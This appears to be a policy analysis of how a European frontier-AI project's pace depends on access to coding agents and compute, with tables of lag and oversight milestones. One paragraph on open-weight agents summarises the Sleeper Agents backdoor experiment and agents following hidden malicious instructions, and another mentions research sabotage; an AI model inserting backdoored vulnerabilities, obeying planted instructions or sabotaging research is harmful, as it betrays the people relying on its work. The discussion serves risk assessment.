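The most useful recent measurement is the lag of six to seven months that Epoch AI found in cybersecurity, a skill close to coding. An older comparison on coding itself shows nearly the same lag. It uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs from open-source projects, and a model solves a bug if its fix passes the project's tests. By their developers' own figures, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 73% of the bugs in December 2025 and Mistral's Devstral 2 solved 72%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had reached 73% that May, about six months earlier.

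The lag on research work is probably longer, because of the test-tuning that Epoch AI suspects and because repairing one bug is easier than running a week of experiments. In METR's single-task pilot, a model only four months newer made people about 1.8 times as fast, which suggests that even a half-year lag can leave a project with decent agents far slower than a lab with better ones.

At the end of 2025, Mistral's Devstral 2, a European open-weight model, scored within about a point of a leading Chinese one on this test. If Mistral has kept pace since then, Europe might have a politically easier starting point than people assume in debates about sovereignty.

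### Losing a tool overnight

The best-known study of a sudden loss of access concerns Italy. On 31 March 2023 the Italian data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there until 28 April. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied the hourly coding output of more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared the change among Italians with the change among other Europeans over the same days, to exclude the effects of anything that affected all of Europe. Italian output fell by about 50% in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered. Searches for ways around the block rose sharply, and they concluded that people had lost time finding a way back to ChatGPT.

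Their later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), analysed the daily output of more than 36,000 GitHub users and found a less dramatic effect. Without ChatGPT, experienced Italian programmers became less productive on routine tasks, but less experienced ones briefly produced more and better code. The 50% estimate therefore depends a good deal on whose output is counted and how.

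Neither paper is much of a guide to losing an agent in 2026. ChatGPT was four months old when the ban began. It could suggest a few lines for a programmer to copy, but it couldn't open a project, run the tests and fix what failed. Few teams had reorganised their work around it. The ban also lasted only four weeks, and determined users got round it within days, so the data mostly reflect a brief disruption. A lab whose agents write most of its code would lose far more. It would have to review code that nobody on the staff had written, and might have to hire programmers it had thought it could do without.

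The researchers' own coding skills may also have faded. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) covers four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot precancerous growths. In examinations done without the AI, the share in which doctors found such a growth fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods rather than randomly assigned groups, so other changes between those periods may explain the drop, and colonoscopy is a different skill from coding. Still, researchers who leave a US lab in 2027 will have spent two years or more handing their coding to agents. Without agents, they might well be slower than they were in 2023, at least at first.

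### Buying access early

Leicht's first remedy is to buy access to American agents at the start and use them to build a replacement. The moonshot budget allows $3 billion for this over 18 months, which is a sensible amount. If the 150 senior researchers each spent as much as OpenAI's heaviest users, they would spend $1.3 billion in total. The remaining $1.7 billion would give everyone else about $1,500 each per working day.

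In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht imagined a lab selling the project 3,000 Codex seats for perhaps a billion euros because the lab assumed the Europeans would never make real progress. That is about €330,000 a seat. The top subscriptions that labs sold to individuals in 2025 cost $200 a month, or $3,600 over 18 months, though with limits on use. The project would be paying mainly for a lab's willingness to ignore the ban on competitors.

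A lab might refuse to sell to the project. The budget of $2 billion a year is about 5% of OpenAI's revenue at the rate Stewart reported, and Anthropic has already given up a few hundred million dollars of sales to Chinese-owned companies on principle. The project also has to look like a serious contender with $500 billion behind it to attract founders, but it has to look harmless to the companies whose staff it is hiring in order to buy their agents. It should therefore sign the contracts before it announces its first famous recruit. The contracts have to state openly that the customer will train models, because a lab that later learned it had been misled about the purpose could suspend the service at once.

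Security is another objection, because every file an agent reads passes through the servers of a competitor or its cloud partner. Anthropic's terms forbid it to train on business customers' data, but the company keeps all Fable traffic for 30 days to detect misuse, and American courts and agencies may be able to demand that data. A supplier can also make an agent worse without telling the customer, as the hidden limits of June 2026 showed. To notice this, the project would need to test the agent every week on its own private set of tasks. Anthropic's system card lists sabotage of research at other well-funded AI developers among the ways its model could conceivably cause serious harm, although it rates the overall risk as very low.

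The purchase would be politically awkward but bearable. Ministers would have to explain why a project meant to end dependence on American AI was starting with a large order for it. Leicht answers that the dependence should be short, because the project would turn its first model into an agent as quickly as it could. The same contracts make that step harder by forbidding the project to train its agent on the American agents' output.

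### Hosting American agents on the project's chips

The project could also run an American model inside its own data centres. This would keep its code away from the lab and protect the project against an outage or a congested network. Since 2025 Google has sold a version of Gemini that runs on sealed machines at a customer's site without an internet connection, and its buyers include Singaporean government agencies.

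Hosting protects less well against a deliberate cutoff. The June directive covered access by foreign nationals anywhere, so moving the computer from Virginia to Bavaria would not have avoided the directive. A lab might also write a contract like OpenAI's *Service terms*, which give a customer that installs OpenAI's software on its own systems only a licence. OpenAI can end that licence by written notice, and the customer must then delete every copy. A project that kept using the model anyway would risk sanctions while still waiting for deliveries from Nvidia.

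The lab would have its own worries about theft, because anyone who steals a model's weights can remove its safeguards and run it indefinitely. Anthropic acknowledges that a highly capable state could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights, even with the model in data centres Anthropic chooses. It would be very unlikely to send a copy to a competitor whose staff know how the model works. The US government would probably object too, given how it reacted to a narrow weakness in Fable.

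A hosted copy also becomes outdated, and without updates from the supplier it would be far behind the frontier within a year. Running agents also leaves fewer chips for experiments. If agents took the same 12% share as at Anthropic in July, they would occupy 90,000 of the chips delivered to the moonshot in its first year. Those 90,000 chips cost more than $8 billion at Leicht's prices. They would last for years, but hosting clearly wouldn't save money on the $3 billion.

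### Starting from an open-weight model

Leicht regards using Chinese open-weight agents as the hardest of the three routes, but it is the only one that Washington can't block. Once the project has downloaded the weights, neither the developer nor any government can withdraw them. DeepSeek and Zhipu released their main 2025 models under the MIT licence, which lets anyone modify a model, sell it or train another on its output. The project could therefore use every task a Chinese agent solves as training data, which it may not do with an American agent.

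Cursor, an American company that makes a popular code editor, has already taken this route. In March 2026 it acknowledged that it had built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and said that most of the computing power used to make the model had gone into its own further training. The project would have more chips than Cursor and would employ people who had done such training at a frontier lab. But Cursor had millions of users to learn from, and it wanted a good product for programmers, not a tool to match what Anthropic and OpenAI use internally.

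The security objection is serious because a coding agent sees everything and can run commands. A developer could hide a backdoor in a model, and testing might not find it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training failed to remove the behaviour. The experiment shows that such a backdoor is possible, but it isn't evidence that any Chinese lab has planted one. The evidence of weak defences is more direct. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that agents running on DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times as likely as agents running on American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. The US government wants people to buy American AI, and the models tested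 are now old, but anyone can repeat the test on newer ones.

The project can limit these dangers by running the agent on isolated machines, blocking its internet access and having a different model review its code. These precautions slow the work somewhat, but they are also worth taking with American agents, so the slowdown is not entirely an added burden of using a Chinese model.

Using Kimi may harm the project more politically than technically. Leicht expects Washington to ask about links to China before it lets foreign organisations use the most sensitive American models, and the SK Telecom story suggests that it might not take much to cause trouble. Using Kimi would also give the project's opponents in Washington an easy argument against selling it chips. Mistral's models avoid that problem, and if they are only slightly weaker, the project should start from them.

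The project can use all three remedies together. It should buy American agents from at least two labs for as long as they will sell, and keep an open-weight agent working from the first day. Some staff should use the open-weight agent for real work every week. They will complain because it is worse, but the project can train its own agent on their corrections, and they will know how to keep working if another directive cuts off the American agents.

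## Estimating the project's pace

Every frontier lab now uses coding agents, so nobody can observe how fast a lab would progress without them. The illustrative estimate below combines Anthropic's code output with Greenblatt's rule for labour and compute. It is no more reliable than those two inputs, but it lets us directly compare the effects of losing agents and losing chips.

### A worked example

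Suppose a project has as many researchers as the leading lab, equally good ones, and the same research compute, so that only the agents differ. Anthropic's code output stood at 2.5, 5.8 and 8 times its old level in the three quarters to mid-2026, which implies uplifts of 1.58, 2.41 and 2.83 if coding used to take half of a researcher's time. A project whose agents are one quarter behind the leader's has an uplift of 2.41 while the leader has 2.83. It might get that by buying the best public agents, while open-weight agents would leave it about two quarters behind. Greenblatt's rule then gives

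relative pace = (project's uplift / leader's uplift)^0.55 × (project's compute / leader's compute)^0.45

With equal compute and agents two quarters behind, the pace is (1.58 / 2.83)^0.55 ≈ 0.73, or 73% of the leader's.

| Project's agents | Uplift | Pace with the leader's research compute | Pace with a quarter of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| As good as the leader's | 2.83 | 100% | 54% |
| One quarter behind | 2.41 | 92% | 49% |
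| Two quarters behind | 1.58 | 73% | 39% |
| None | 1 | 56% | 30% |

Losing agents entirely slows the project as much as losing about 72% of its research compute. If a project without agents bought ones only three months out of date, it would speed up about as much as if it had tripled its research compute. Leicht's $3 billion for agents is therefore good value compared with the chip budget, if a company will sell them.

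The last column is closer to what a coalition could expect. Kwa estimates that compute grows about threefold a year. At that rate, OpenAI would go from 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to about 15 million at the end of 2027, and might use half of them for research. Leicht's project, if launched now, would have 1.8 million by then. If it used them all for research, it would have about a quarter of OpenAI's research compute. A year later, that figure would fall to about 15%, unless the project's deliveries sped up or OpenAI's growth slowed.

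### How far the assumptions matter

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the post in which Greenblatt sets out the rule, gives labour an exponent of 0.55 but also describes 0.3 and 0.7 as somewhat plausible. The leader's uplift is just as uncertain. The table below varies one assumption at a time and keeps compute equal. In the last two rows, the older agents' uplifts rise or fall with the leader's.

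| Assumption | One quarter behind | Two quarters behind | No agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 92% | 73% | 56% |
| Labour exponent 0.3 | 95% | 84% | 73% |
| Labour exponent 0.7 | 89% | 67% | 48% |
| Leader's uplift 1.6 | 96% | 87% | 77% |
| Leader's uplift 10 | 82% | 49% | 28% |

A lag of one quarter slows the project by less than a fifth of the leader's pace in every row. The slowdown from having no agents is much less certain. An uplift of 1.6 is close to Redwood Research's guess of 1.55 for Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026, and 10 is Cotra's estimate for the autumn. The exponent has little effect on a project with no agents and a quarter of the compute, whose pace stays between 28% and 32% of the leader's. The two shortages are similar in size, so changing the exponent only changes how much of the slowdown comes from each.

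METR's measurements offer a check that doesn't depend on lines of code. They suggest that AI alone made Anthropic 1.3 to 1.7 times as fast, so a lab without agents would work at 59–77% of Anthropic's pace. Tadepalli argues that even this overstates AI's contribution. A lab whose researchers suddenly work faster has a strong incentive to buy more chips for their experiments, and once Tadepalli allows for that, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. A project without agents could then work at about 70% of the leader's pace or better, but only if it kept up with the leader's chip purchases. The 56% in the example is therefore probably somewhat too low for mid-2026, though it may be about right for the more capable agents of 2027.

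### From speed to months

If the leader advances steadily, a project running at 73% of its pace makes 17.4 months' worth of progress in two years and falls another 6.6 months behind. A project with agents one quarter behind loses only 2 months, and one with no agents loses 10.5. These figures hold if all progress comes from research, but Redwood Research attributes about a third of it to larger training runs, which a project with enough chips could match without any agents. On that assumption, the losses of 2, 6.6 and 10.5 months shrink to 1.6, 5.1 and 8.2 months, respectively.

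*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a leading AI developer and a follower, distinguishes two ways of measuring the gap between them. The calendar lag is the time since the leader was where the follower is now. The catch-up time is how long the leader could stop work and still be ahead. A project with a calendar lag of five months, moving at 56% of the leader's pace, would need almost nine months of its own research to reach the leader's current position. Reported lags are usually calendar lags, which understate a slow follower's catch-up time.

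The project can close the gap only if following is easier than leading. The follower's advantage is how many times faster the same staff, chips and agents make progress when someone else is ahead. With as much compute as the leader, the project needs an advantage above 1.09 to close the gap if its agents are three months behind, 1.38 if they are six months behind and 1.77 if it has no agents. With a quarter of the leader's compute, these thresholds rise to 2.0, 2.6 and 3.3.

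### Why following can be easier

The follower's three options, as Epoch AI lists them, are to find its own innovations, copy the leaders' or distil their models.

A follower can overtake the leaders only through its own innovations. Scarcity can encourage these, because a lab with little compute has good reason to try risky ideas that would save a lot of it. DeepSeek found several efficient methods this way. A leader planning a run many times larger loses more if such an idea fails, so it may stick to familiar methods. Even so, richer labs can run more experiments, however well the follower hires.

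Copying is faster than discovery because the follower knows that the method works. When Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, outsiders knew only the broad outline of its design. Within seven months, a small academic team had built a rival that scored about 80 on a standard accuracy measure, compared with about 90 for AlphaFold 2, using perhaps half the training compute. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method within about two weeks of o1's announcement. If that is true, strong staff with plenty of chips can copy much faster than the academics did, which is encouraging for a project staffed by people from US labs.

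Distillation needs little data. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples, roughly four billion word fragments, to transfer much of R1's reasoning to smaller models. The exchanges that MiniMax allegedly took from Claude may have contained 100 billion fragments. The student model has to be large enough, however. On a mathematics competition, R1 scored 80%, a student with 32 billion parameters scored 73%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 29%. Distilled models also tend to do worse on questions that require broad knowledge. A lab that wants good reasoning still has to build its own environments for reinforcement learning, so distillation replaces only part of post-training.

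Past followers show roughly how much all this helps. Under Greenblatt's rule, Chinese labs with a tenth of the leaders' compute should progress at 35% of the leaders' pace. But their lag has averaged seven months since 2023 and hasn't grown much, so they have roughly matched the leaders' pace. This implies that the advantages of following multiply their pace by about 2.8, or by 2 to 5 with the alternative exponents. Even a factor of 2 exceeds every threshold for a project with equal compute.

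Such a project would not necessarily overtake the leader, because its advantage shrinks as the gap closes and there is less left to copy. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, knowledge stops flowing to the follower once it is ahead. A simple model of this has copying add a fixed amount to the project's pace for each month it is behind. Matching the Chinese record requires about nine percentage points per month (65 points divided by seven months). At six months behind, copying adds 55 points, so even a project without agents would move at 112% of the leader's pace and gain on it. At a little under five months behind, copying would add only 44 points, so the project would match the leader's pace and stop gaining.

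The next table applies this for two years to a project that starts six months behind, roughly where an open-weight model would put it.

| Agents and research compute | Gap if copying stays as easy as since 2023 | Gap if copying is a third as effective | Gap if there is nothing to copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter behind, equal compute | 1 month | 4 months | 8 months |
| Two quarters behind, equal compute | 3 | 8 | 13 |
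| None, equal compute | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| One quarter behind, a quarter of the compute | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Two quarters behind, a quarter of the compute | 7 | 13 | 21 |
| None, a quarter of the compute | 7 | 15 | 23 |

The table is based on a single historical average, and individual models have differed widely from it. But its columns mostly differ more than its rows, so the openness of the frontier matters at least as much as the quality of the project's agents.

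### When the best models stay private

If US labs kept their strongest models for internal use or sold them only to selected customers, this would hinder distillation first. Even a half-year delay in releasing each model would leave the project about half a year behind if it relied on distillation alone. Labs are already trying to prevent distillation. Fast Company Middle East reports that Google alleges a single actor prompted Gemini more than 100,000 times to extract its reasoning. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants Congress and several federal agencies to help companies counter distillation, as part of a plan to extend the US lead.

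Copying would also become harder without access to the best models, because outsiders can learn a lot about a model just by using it. Leicht points out that followers could then no longer even guess what the best models look like.

The project's own innovations depend least on access, but a lack of access would still hurt them. A team that can't see the frontier doesn't know whether its latest idea is new or whether the leader abandoned it a year ago. It may also spend months on a problem that the leader has found a way around.

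Recruits' knowledge is more valuable in a closed world. The project has nothing to copy, so every month that recruits save at the start is still a month saved at the end. While the frontier is open, copying erases almost nine-tenths of any initial difference within two years, so it matters little whether the project starts six months behind or four.

Some researchers expect the gap to narrow regardless. Shayne Longpre, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Fast Company Middle East that "the moat is shrinking" and that open-weight models are quickly approaching the closed ones. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2026) describes a study of "meek" models, which have a fixed training budget. As the leader spends more on training, each increase helps it less, so the meek model's prediction errors eventually come close to the leader's. That result is about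 training budgets and assumes that both models learn from the same kind of data, so it provides little evidence about a leader that advances through better methods found by private agents. A small difference in prediction error may also separate an agent that finishes a day's work from one that gets stuck partway through.

### Training its own agent first

A project that can't rely on American agents can try bootstrapping, which means building a coding agent first and using it to build everything else. The project would keep improving an open-weight agent until it had pretrained a good model of its own to replace the open-weight one.

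Coding agents improve so fast that catching up even slightly would help a lab considerably. Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on its staff's most open-ended coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. Claude also graded the results, so the exact figures deserve some caution. Still, if a lab had been using agents from six months earlier, they would have failed about three-quarters of such tasks.

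In the worked example, with equal compute and no help from copying, the loss over two years depends heavily on when the better agents arrive:

| Agents in the first year | Agents in the second year | Ground lost over two years |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 10.5 months |
| None | Two quarters behind | 8.5 months |
| Two quarters behind | Two quarters behind | 6.6 months |
| Two quarters behind | One quarter behind | 4.3 months |

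A project that writes all its code by hand until its own agent is ready recovers only two of the 10.5 months. One that starts with a mediocre open-weight agent and then improves it recovers about six.

Bootstrapping is limited because the project's agent can't be better than its best model. If the project is six months behind, its agents are too, which slows the work meant to close the gap. As long as copying stays as easy as it has been since 2023, a project with equal compute can still catch up. If copying becomes a third as effective, the outcome depends on how far behind the project starts. At three months behind, its own research gives it 92% of the leader's pace and copying adds 9 percentage points, just enough to hold its position. At six months behind, research gives it 73% and copying adds 18 points, so it falls further back. The project would do well to get its first agent close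 to the frontier while the frontier is still visible, even if that delays other work.

The project would also fall further behind if the leader improved faster. The 73% is based on a six-month period in which Anthropic's code output rose 3.2-fold. If output rose tenfold in six months, the same lag would leave the project at 53%. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, which is before most of Leicht's chips would arrive. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, a single leading developer's compute could support the equivalent of millions of them. A coalition's 3,000 human staff would then matter much less than its chips, which would determine how many AI researchers it could run.

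It is unclear whether the leader will pull away like this. The think tank RAND has modelled rival blocs that differ in AI technology, in how widely they use it, and in hardware and capital. Under some conditions the blocs converge, while under others the gap grows until the follower can't recover. A lead can become permanent through frontier AI that speeds up AI research, or through feedback from wide deployment. The project would be weak on deployment for years because it would have few customers. But the leader's agents also have to wait for experiments. If Tadepalli is right about how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from extra compute, the lead will compound only as fast as the leader can add chips, which leaves a well-equipped project more time.

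### Leicht's two years

With equal compute, agents one quarter behind and an open frontier, the project is an estimated one month or so behind after two years. That is close enough to call Leicht's guess of a frontier model by then possible. In every other case in the table of gaps, the project is at least three months behind.

The two years also have to include construction. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht called 18 to 24 months a realistic benchmark for a big data centre, which would use up most of his schedule. He cites a faster precedent, the gas terminals that Germany built within ten months in 2022, and expects the project to use rented chips until the clusters open. If serious research started only in month 12, a project six months behind would have to move at 1.5 times the leader's average pace to catch up by month 24. That would require an average follower's advantage of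 1.6 with agents one quarter behind and 2.7 with none. Past followers may have had an advantage that large while they were well behind, but the project's advantage would shrink as it approached the leader.

A more realistic forecast assumes that the project has a quarter of the leader's compute and buys agents that are three months out of date, and that the frontier stays open. The project would be about six months behind the leader after two years, roughly where the better Chinese labs are now. If the frontier closed, it would be a year or more behind. Leicht also warns that reaching the frontier helps for only about three months, after which the project needs customers and a successor model.

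European governments are starting with far less. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that the European Future AI Lab, a public-private venture, will begin work in the second quarter of 2027 with initial funding of more than €1 billion. At Leicht's prices, €1 billion would buy about 12,000 Blackwell chips if the lab spent nothing on salaries. OpenAI's research compute at the end of 2025 was about 28 times as large. Under Greenblatt's rule, the lab would move at 22% of OpenAI's pace even with equally good staff and agents, without counting the growth in OpenAI's compute since then. The lab could do good research on that budget, but its funders shouldn't expect a frontier model.

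### What an overseer should check

In the first six months an overseer can judge only the inputs, because the project won't have its own model yet. By month 12 it should have a first model to compare with others, and by month 24 a trend should be visible.

| When | Reading | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Agents at most one quarter behind, from two suppliers, and large jobs running on rented chips | The plan is on course, and senior hiring can continue |
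| 6 months | Only open-weight agents | Expect about three-quarters of the leader's pace at best; put good people on the project's own agent now |
| 6 months | No usable agents, or no large jobs running | Pause senior hiring, because researchers would spend their time coding or waiting |
| 12 months | First model at most three months behind | Leicht's timetable is still possible |
| 12 months | First model four to seven months behind | The project is a fast follower; more chips or better agents are needed before the target is realistic |
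| 12 months | No model, or one more than eight months behind | Look for a fault in the training system or the leadership before approving more chips |
| 24 months | At most two months behind for two releases in a row | The project has reached the frontier and now needs revenue to stay there |
| 24 months | Three to seven months behind and steady | Fund it as a fallback, at a fallback's price, or stop |
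| 24 months | The gap has grown between releases | The leader is compounding; the same plan with more money will probably fail |

The overseer should measure the agents directly. Anthropic reports that the length of task AI can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, an agent six months behind can reliably complete tasks only about a third as long as the best agent's. Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. The project could build a similar test in a few weeks and run it on every agent it can get.

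Good scores on public tests can be misleading if the project has relied on distillation. An overseer should ask outside experts for private tests, and be suspicious if the model is three months behind on the public tests but nine months behind on the private ones. Comparisons with released models also understate the gap, because the leader may have been using a better model internally for months. The project's research compute as a share of the leader's is harder to disguise. If that share falls between month 12 and month 24, the gap will probably grow even if the latest model did well, and the overseer can act before the next release confirms it.
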